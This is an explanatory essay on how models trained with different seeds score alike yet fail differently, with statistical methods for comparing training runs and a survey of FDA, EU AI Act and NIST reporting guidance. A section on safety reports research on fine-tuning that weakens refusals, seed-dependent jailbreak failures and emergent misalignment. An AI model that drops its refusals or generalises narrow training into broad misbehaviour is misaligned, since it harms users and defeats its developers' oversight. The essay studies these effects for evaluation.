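Two runs of one pipeline can have the same average score and still fail on different slices or under different shifts. For example, the ImageNet networks that Jordan trained were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed measurably on drawings. A developer can therefore look for a run that avoids an important failure, but another seed won't help if all the runs fail in the same place.

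### Many models with one score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on familiar data. Let F be the set of models the pipeline could return, and let R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] be the expected loss of model f on cases from the training distribution P. If ε is the largest difference in loss that a developer would ignore, we can write the near-optimal models as

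F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ lowest R_P in F + ε}.

A pipeline that checks only R_P can't distinguish between the members of F*, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one it returns. This is a problem only if the members behave differently in use, as when their losses on some new distribution differ widely.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Of N people, S are still susceptible, I are infected and R have recovered:

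dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D, dR/dt = I/D.

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. The simulated data follow these equations exactly, so the only task is to work out β and D from the early case numbers. But early on nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I.

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data fix this rate but not β and D separately, whereas the peak depends on their product. From the equations, the largest share of people infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). These three epidemics all start with 10% growth a day:

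| Infectious period D | Transmission rate β | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.10 | 0.4% |
| 5 days | 0.30 | 6% |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 30% |

In the paper's example, two forecasts fit the early data equally well, but their peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast that the fitting algorithm returned depended on its starting guess for D. Epidemiologists avoid this by adding outside information, such as measurements of how the virus develops in patients.

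The same problem appears in real genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one of them with almost the same result. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of these variants. The models were about equally accurate on British participants in the UK Biobank, but their accuracy on other participants varied far more. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

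### Are the differences between runs real?

For neural networks, nobody can write down F*, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They retrain a model several times, usually changing only the seed, confirm that the in-distribution scores are nearly equal, and then run stress tests. They judge the variation in the results by three criteria:

- Size. The scores should vary much more on the stress test than on familiar data, or about as much as they do between different model designs.
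- Unpredictability. If a run's in-distribution score predicts its stress-test score, the runs weren't really equivalent, and a developer could choose between them in the usual way.
- Systematic difference. The runs should differ by more than chance errors on a finite test set would produce.

They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images, 30 times, varying the seed and the way the initial weights were drawn. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The damaged images are from ImageNet-C at its highest strength.

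| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The result for pixelated images clearly meets the first and third criteria. The standard deviation is more than 20 times that on ordinary photographs. With 50,000 test images, chance could account for a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points if the runs made their errors independently.

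The evidence that ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict these failures is weaker. For each kind of damage, the 95% interval for the correlation with ImageNet accuracy included zero, but with 50 runs the interval extends nearly 0.3 to either side of the estimate, so a modest correlation remains possible. For BiT on ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so ImageNet accuracy helped predict that result.

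On ObjectNet, the runs varied so little that the size of the variation doesn't show whether they fail in the same places. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the variation they would expect if errors were distributed at random among the runs. The actual variation was significantly larger for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001), but not on ImageNet (p = 0.20 and 0.47, respectively).

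### A new camera and four skin types

The same tests gave less certain results on medical images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model ten times to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, then tested each version on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. The AUC varied more between runs on these images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

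This z-test tests whether the two standard deviations are equal. But even if all ten models were equally good, their scores would be spread more widely on the smaller set, by a factor of about √(3,712/287), or 3.6. The significant result therefore doesn't establish that the new camera caused the extra variation. A comparison of two of the ten models gives more direct evidence. Their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for each familiar camera, but the quality of the match differed markedly for the new one. This comparison is limited, however, to two selected models and one new camera.

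The second model classifies skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues again compared ten runs, using a permutation test to check whether accuracy on each skin type varied more between runs than chance would explain. For this test, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images.

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
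| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stood out. If the seed had no special effect on any skin type, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, so the result isn't significant. D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory. It is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more runs, but it doesn't establish that the gap between skin types depends on the seed.

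### Equal accuracy, different shortcuts

The evidence from language models is much stronger. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On familiar data (the MNLI development set), all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

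They then ran the HANS stress test. On the sentence types below, a model that relies entirely on the shared-word shortcut scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%.

| Type of sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In the first type, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Some runs never classified such pairs correctly and others usually did, although their ordinary scores differed by at most about one point.

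McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that fit the training data equally well, and that the seed decides which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the 100 models formed two groups, one that used sentence structure and one that relied on shared words. The weights of one model can be gradually changed into those of another in the same group while the loss stays low, but moving between groups crosses a region of high loss.

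Models can also use social stereotypes as shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT model with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to decide whether a pronoun refers to a person named by profession or to someone else in the sentence. The wording always determines the answer, so the pronoun's gender shouldn't matter. For each profession, the team measured how much a model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender. They then correlated these changes with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

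Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5% for all 100 models, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of system, so changing only the seed varied the correlation about as much as changing the design. A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its gender correlation (a rank correlation of 0.08). On the task of rating how similar two sentences are, the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

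### How much depends on the pretraining seed?

In both tasks, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations. The ratio of the variance between pretraining runs to the variance within them was 8 to 10 times what we would expect if the pretraining seed made no difference. On StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences, the overall scores of the five pretrained models differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020 were closer together than that, even though they differed in size, design and training data.

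Five pretraining runs can show that such differences exist but are too few to estimate their usual size. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) therefore pretrained a standard-sized BERT 25 times, each with a different seed, and trained five pronoun-resolution models on top of each. Accuracy was about 63% across seeds, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range comes from the second stage of training. To separate the two stages, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five results for each pretraining seed. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of five results drawn at random from all the results. Pretraining therefore accounts for roughly 80% of the variance in the per-seed averages, since 1 − (0.05/0.11)² = 0.79.

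They then trained 25 pronoun-resolution models on each of five pretrained copies. Four of the copies looked more alike than before, but the fifth still stood out, with a gender correlation of 0.57 against 0.37 for the copy they compared it with (p = 0.009). They made this comparison after seeing the results, and five copies form ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and the analysis of all 25 seeds is better evidence.

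The pretraining seed also affects which individual answers are wrong. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI cases, while two from different copies agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS cases where the shortcut fails, agreement was 88.3% and 81.9%, so the pretraining seed mattered more on the stress test.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues studied models newer than BERT in the same way. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026), they measured bias in the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their seed. They used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype. A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference.

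The overall scores were stable, with standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, the overall scores differed by at most 3.94 points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a stable overall score can hide large differences in one type of bias.

That may be true, but this slice has only 72 sentence pairs, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If the seed affected each pair independently, the standard deviation could be as high as 5.9 points, and ten scores would then typically span about 18 points. The actual standard deviation is probably smaller, because some pairs get the same result from every seed. But physical appearance was also one of ten categories, and the widest of ten ranges is partly due to luck. A shuffling test like the one for skin types would give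 a clearer answer.

### Does safety depend on the seed?

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and gave every model 440 unsafe requests. A model's harmfulness score is the share of these requests it fulfilled.

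Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, so the weakening didn't depend on the choice of seed, though its size varied. In the most extreme case, the score after four passes through the data was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Chance could explain much of that gap. At these scores, the standard error on 440 requests is about 2 points, so the scores of five equally harmful models would typically span 4 to 5 points. Fraser and colleagues measured 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and the widest of 20 such ranges could easily reach 8 points. The study is therefore good evidence that runs share a failure, but weak evidence that some seeds give safer models.

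In a larger experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which prompts 150 small safety-trained models failed to refuse. The failures were nearly the same across post-training seeds (a correlation of 0.98) but differed more across pretraining seeds (0.81). Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference (0.78).

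Seeds also matter in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where others first found it, and then tested 12 open models with several seeds each. Only two showed it consistently across seeds, so a single run is poor evidence about whether a given model is susceptible. The count doesn't measure how much the seed matters, because the other ten may include both models that never showed the effect and models that showed it with only some seeds.

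### When to choose another run, and when to change the training

On HANS, some failures depend on the seed and others occur in every run. When subject and object were swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across 100 runs, so a developer could improve the result by choosing among them. That would not help much with passive sentences, where the best run scored 4%. The runs also shared failures on ordinary examples. All 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples wrong. Some of these examples arguably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world.

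Choosing among runs requires labelled cases from the relevant stress test, plus fresh ones to check the chosen run. It also takes more runs when several behaviours matter. D'Amour and colleagues found that a run's score on one language stress test was usually only weakly related to its score on another. If three scores are unrelated, only one run in 64 will be in the top quarter on all of them. Yahia and colleagues found a similar problem with bias. The seed closest to neutral on one benchmark wasn't the closest on the other, and the seeds' rankings kept changing during training. They conclude that choosing a seed is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce bias.

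Combining the runs does not replace choosing among them, even though averaging many models often raises accuracy on familiar data. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the runs averaged only 19% accuracy on the sentences with subject and object swapped. Most runs relied on the shortcut, so a majority vote would usually pick the wrong answer.

Adding a constraint to training can be better than searching for a seed that happens to give a robust model, and it needn't lower the score on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, using three network designs with five seeds each. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed unrelated blood tests, the models did worse and their scores spread further apart. The models had partly learned the hospital's routine, such as when doctors order tests, and some relied on it more than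 others. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on familiar data. Removing the time stamps also prevents models from relying on that unreliable signal, whatever their seed.

This doesn't work as easily when the shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, in which case the best model on such data must use them, and any good run will share the failure. The remedy is to change the data or the objective, for instance by collecting unmarked images, even if the score on the original test falls.

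Sellam and colleagues measured the effect of one such change in the data. They trained each of their 25 models a little longer on text in which they had randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns. The average gender correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), and it fell for most seeds, while accuracy hardly changed. Pretraining 25 new models entirely on such text gave a lower average, 0.19, but the difference between the two methods might be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.13 when they resampled both the seeds and the 60 professions with replacement. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which would have made the difference look well established.

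Fraser and colleagues found that the content of the data also mattered. A model fine-tuned on its own answers was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on people's answers to the same questions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training earlier often avoids emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for better-behaved models. None of the strong runs was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that choosing among runs wouldn't have helped on that task, although they tried only a limited set of schedules.

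A developer needs enough runs, including some from different pretrained weights, to conclude that a failure is shared. If five runs all fail, up to 45% of all runs could still succeed (at 95% confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%). Runs that start from the same pretrained weights may also share a failure that another pretraining run would avoid. Few developers can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model, but they can fine-tune several existing pretrained models and check whether the failure appears in all of them.

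## How are the three checks run together, and what do reporting rules ask for?

To learn whether a failure depends on the seed, a developer has to score several training runs on the same slices and shifted data, so the three checks share most of their work. Training usually takes the most effort and compute, and once the runs exist, scoring each of them on a few more test sets adds little unless the new cases still need labels.

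### A combined procedure

Suppose a team is deciding whether to replace training method A with method B. It can combine the checks as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the decision rule. The rule names the main comparisons, the smallest difference that matters and what happens if the results are unclear.
2. Choose the slices and shifted test sets, and count the cases in each to see what differences they could detect. Set aside some labelled data for step 6.
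3. Train each method several times with equal effort on tuning. Vary the data split and data order as well as the initial weights.
4. Score every run on every case and keep the individual results.
5. For each test set and slice, report the average, the spread between runs and a confidence interval for the difference between the methods.
6. Search for weak slices that weren't on the list, and test any surprising one on the data from step 2.

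Step 4 produces a table with a row for each run and a column for each test case, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is that run's score. The average of a column over one method's runs estimates how often the method gets that case right. Slice scores and shifted scores use only some of the columns, and comparing one method's rows gives the spread between seeds. A team that keeps only the overall averages can't later compare the methods case by case or score a new slice.

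Steps 1 and 2 come first because a combined evaluation produces many comparisons. Two test sets and ten slices give 12. If these are independent and the methods are equally good, a team that picks its headline result after seeing all 12 has a 46% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level by luck.

Official advice on language models follows the same order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators. It says evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and use a power analysis to check whether the test has enough questions.

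*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) was an early tool for combining checks. Existing software for language tasks mostly handled one kind of test at a time. Robustness Gym put four kinds into one report: subgroups of the data, altered inputs, deliberate attacks and separate test sets. In one sample report, a BERT model that judges how two sentences are related had an accuracy of 90.9% on the ordinary test set and 65.8% after simulated typing mistakes.

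The weakest of the report's nine subgroups had an accuracy of 79.5%, but only 39 cases. The Wilson interval runs from about 64% to 89%, and a Bonferroni correction for nine subgroups raises its upper end to 92%, so the weakness could be due to chance. The typing result is based on more than 9,000 cases and is far more reliable. The sample report describes a single trained model, so it can't show whether training with another seed would have given better results on the typing mistakes.

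### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains methods A and B with five seeds each and measures accuracy on an in-distribution test set and on data from one new site.

| Seed | A, in-distribution | B, in-distribution | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 74 | 76 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 78 | 69 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 71 | 73 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 77 | 78 |
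| 5 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 75 | 70 |
| Average | 91.2 | 91.6 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The team decided in advance to adopt B if it is significantly better on in-distribution data and the 95% interval for the shifted data rules out a loss of more than 2 points. Because B has to meet both conditions, the two tests need no correction for multiple testing.

B leads by 0.4 points on in-distribution data. The variances of single runs are 0.05 for A and 0.065 for B, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.05 + 0.065)/5), or 0.15 points. With five runs per method, a lead must be at least 2.31 standard errors, or 0.35 points, to pass a t-test. B's lead passes, with a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.75 points. B also scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairings of an A run with a B run, and ties in one.

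On the shifted data, A's lead is more than four times as large, at 1.8 points, but it is still too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. The variances are now 7.5 and 14.7, so the standard error is √((7.5 + 14.7)/5), or 2.1 points, and the threshold is 4.9. The interval for A's lead runs from about −3.1 to 6.7 points. A team that trained only with seed 1 would have seen B ahead by 2 points, while a team that used only seed 2 would have seen A ahead by 9.

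B therefore meets the first condition but fails the second, because it could be almost 7 points worse at the new site. This doesn't show that B is worse there, but a team that read "no significant difference" as "no difference" would have adopted B without evidence that it was safe.

The second condition was also nearly impossible to meet with five runs. Even if the methods were equally good at the new site, the team would need about 58 runs of each to have a 90% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss. Detecting a true difference of 1.8 points with the same power would take about 72 runs of each. With a few pilot runs before step 1, the team could have roughly estimated the spread, then accepted a wider margin or looked for a way to make training more stable.

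The interval for B's lead covers only seed noise on these test cases. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, and the difference between the two methods' success rates varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.15. The choice of cases then adds a standard error of 0.15 points, which raises the total standard error to 0.21 points. B's lead is then 1.9 standard errors, which is not significant. The team can say that B does better on this test set, but not yet that it would do better on new cases from the same source.

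### The slice of 300 cases

The team had also named one in-distribution slice of 300 cases in advance. The first run of A gets 240 of them right (80%), and the first run of B gets 228 (76%). If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 3.4 and an interval from −2.6 to 10.6, so the slice is too small to show whether A or B is better on it.

Both models answered the same cases, though, so the difference in their accuracy depends only on the cases that exactly one of them gets right. If, of the n cases, A alone is right on b and B alone on c, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here b − c is always 12, but b + c is smaller when the models share more of their mistakes.

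| Only A is right | Only B is right | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 46 | 3.4 points | −2.6 to 10.6 |
| 36 | 24 | 2.6 points | −1.0 to 9.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.5 points | 1.1 to 6.9 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. In the last row, the models make nearly the same mistakes, and A's lead is significant. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to keep the full table of results.

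This result would still apply only to the two trained models. To make a claim about the methods, the team should use all ten runs and resample both the runs and the cases, much as Sellam and colleagues resampled both seeds and professions. If the slice had come from a search instead of the list in step 2, the team would also need to confirm A's lead on the data it had set aside, whatever the interval for that lead.

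### Seeds, test cases or new sites?

Further money can buy more training runs, more labelled cases or data from another site. A simple formula for the squared standard error of the difference between two methods shows what each purchase does:

(σ_A² + σ_B²)/k + s²/n + g²/m

Here k is the number of runs per method, n the total number of test cases and m the number of sites. The first term is seed noise. The s in the second term is how much the true difference between the methods varies from case to case, and the g in the third is how much it varies from site to site. Adding runs, test cases or sites shrinks only the corresponding term, so the money should go to the largest term that it can reduce cheaply.

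For the shifted data in the example, the first term is 22.2/5, or 4.4. If the site supplied 2,000 cases and s is 30 points, the second term is 0.45. Leaving sites aside for now, the standard error is 2.2 points. Doubling the number of cases barely changes it, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 1.6.

For a fixed budget, the formula gives the smallest error when the number of units of each kind is proportional to √(variance/price). If a pair of runs, one per method, costs $400 and a labelled case costs $2, the best mix is about 90 cases per pair. A team with 2,000 cases would then need about 22 runs per method before more labels were worth buying.

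The 300-case slice needs more cases, and more seeds can't make up for them. To detect a true difference of 4 points between two finished models 90% of the time, the team would need about 2,250 cases without pairing. With pairing, it would need about 1,300 if exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the cases.

Adding seeds or cases does not reduce the third term, and it cannot be estimated from one site. If the difference between A and B varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for hospitals in general is at least 3 points with one hospital and 1.7 with three. Even with three hospitals, the t-test threshold would be about 7.4 points, so the test could detect only a large difference. A team that will use the model at one known hospital can ignore this term and collect more cases there. If the claim is about new hospitals in general, adding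 a second and third site should usually come before running more seeds.

Evaluators testing a finished language model choose between asking more questions and making more attempts at each. NIST fits a regression to results from 22 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Its February 2026 report describes two sets of reasoning questions on which the models it compared averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical arguments, difficulty varied less, and answers to the same question varied more. Extra questions should therefore help more with the table set, and extra attempts more with the logic set.

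Statistical models can also reduce the number of attempts needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to the tasks' success rates, so that results on some tasks inform the estimates for others. With five attempts per task, the estimates tracked a reference based on 80. Running fewer attempts costs less, but the tasks still have to resemble the ones that matter to the user. The International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

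### What if only one training run is affordable?

A team with one training run can still support a claim about the model it trained by testing that model thoroughly on subgroups and shifted data. If it ships exactly that model, it doesn't need to know what another seed would have produced.

For a claim about the method, the team has to borrow an estimate of the seed noise, for instance from smaller versions of the model or from published runs of a similar pipeline. The difference between two single runs must be about 2.77 standard deviations to be significant. In the invented example, that is about 0.7 points in-distribution and 9.2 points under shift, so even the 9-point lead with seed 2 would not be significant. A borrowed estimate can also be too low. In the repeated Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, both failures occurred at the largest size, so a team that measured the noise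 on the smaller models would have missed them.

Another option is to repeat only the last stage of training, which takes less compute. Fine-tuning one pretrained model five times shows how much the fine-tuning seed matters, but any peculiarity of the pretrained weights affects all five runs. Several checkpoints from one run have the same limitation. The report should state that there was one run and give the source of any estimate borrowed from another pipeline, so readers can judge whether the two pipelines are similar enough.

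### Medical devices in the United States

The most detailed official text on these checks is the draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA, which regulates such devices in the United States, published in January 2025. The guidance is not binding, but finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

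In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers fix the study protocol, success criteria and subgroup analysis before the validation study begins, and keep the test data hidden from the model's developers. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. For data from new sources, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should also test how foreseeable changes in the inputs affect the model's performance, where the risk justifies it.

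The statistical advice resembles the procedure above. Main results typically need 95% confidence intervals, and the FDA generally does not accept a main analysis based on the estimate alone. A comparison between a diagnostic device and its alternative should use the same patients for both, so that differences in case difficulty cancel out. If a patient contributes several observations, the interval has to allow for their correlation.

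Requirements are weaker for subgroups, which need enough patients for a significant result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. Otherwise a "reasonable" number is enough. A manufacturer could report the 300-case slice from the example without establishing which model is better on it. This compromise is understandable, since full power for every subgroup could make a study unaffordable, but a subgroup result that shows no problem doesn't prove that there is none.

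The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality inputs before they reach the model. If two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model, the one that discards more photos may look more accurate only because it has dropped difficult cases. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the result as if the model had got all of them wrong. The same concern applies to subgroup results such as IBM's figure for darker-skinned women, which counted only confident answers.

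Repeatability in the draft means measuring the same patient again with the same operator and device, and does not cover retraining with another seed. This makes sense for a regulator that authorises one finished device, like the blood-cell instrument in Dietterich's example. It makes less sense when a manufacturer plans to retrain, because a retrained model may have the same average score but fail on different patients. The FDA lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes, and such a plan should include the slices and shifted data on which the manufacturer will test each new version.

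### The European Union's AI Act

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Article 15 sets no minimum score or test, and it leaves measurement methods to future work that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

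These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. An amendment that took effect a few days before then moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, *Article 113* as amended sets the date at 2 August 2028.

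### Guidance for evaluators and authors

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its February 2026 report, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The regression described above gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

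NIST announced an earlier draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers the whole process from setting objectives to reporting results. In a response to it, *NIST benchmark reliability* argues that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. The response draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, though it calls its findings preliminary.

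The TRIPOD+AI checklist, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, covers papers on clinical prediction models. Authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe any differences between sites that they examined. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS also has a checklist for papers, which asks authors whether they report error bars or other information on statistical significance, and which sources of variation the error bars capture. Authors can meet that request with error bars that capture only variation from initial weights, but readers then at least know that the error bars leave out data noise.

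### How often do authors report these things?

The available counts of reporting are low, but they measure different things. Goel and colleagues examined all 3,301 models on Hugging Face at the time of their 2021 paper. About 65% had a model card, a page where developers describe the model, but only 28% had a card with anything in it. Only 197 models, or 6.0%, came with any evaluation results.

That figure is old, and many of those models were probably experiments that nobody meant to promote. In Choi and colleagues' more recent survey, 1% of the fine-tuned models came with results from more than one training run. The closest figure for research papers comes from Bethard, who found risky seed use in more than half of a sample. None of these surveys counted how often authors reported slices, shifted data and repeated runs together, but the share can't exceed 1% for the fine-tuned models in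 Choi and colleagues' sample, since only 1% had repeated runs.
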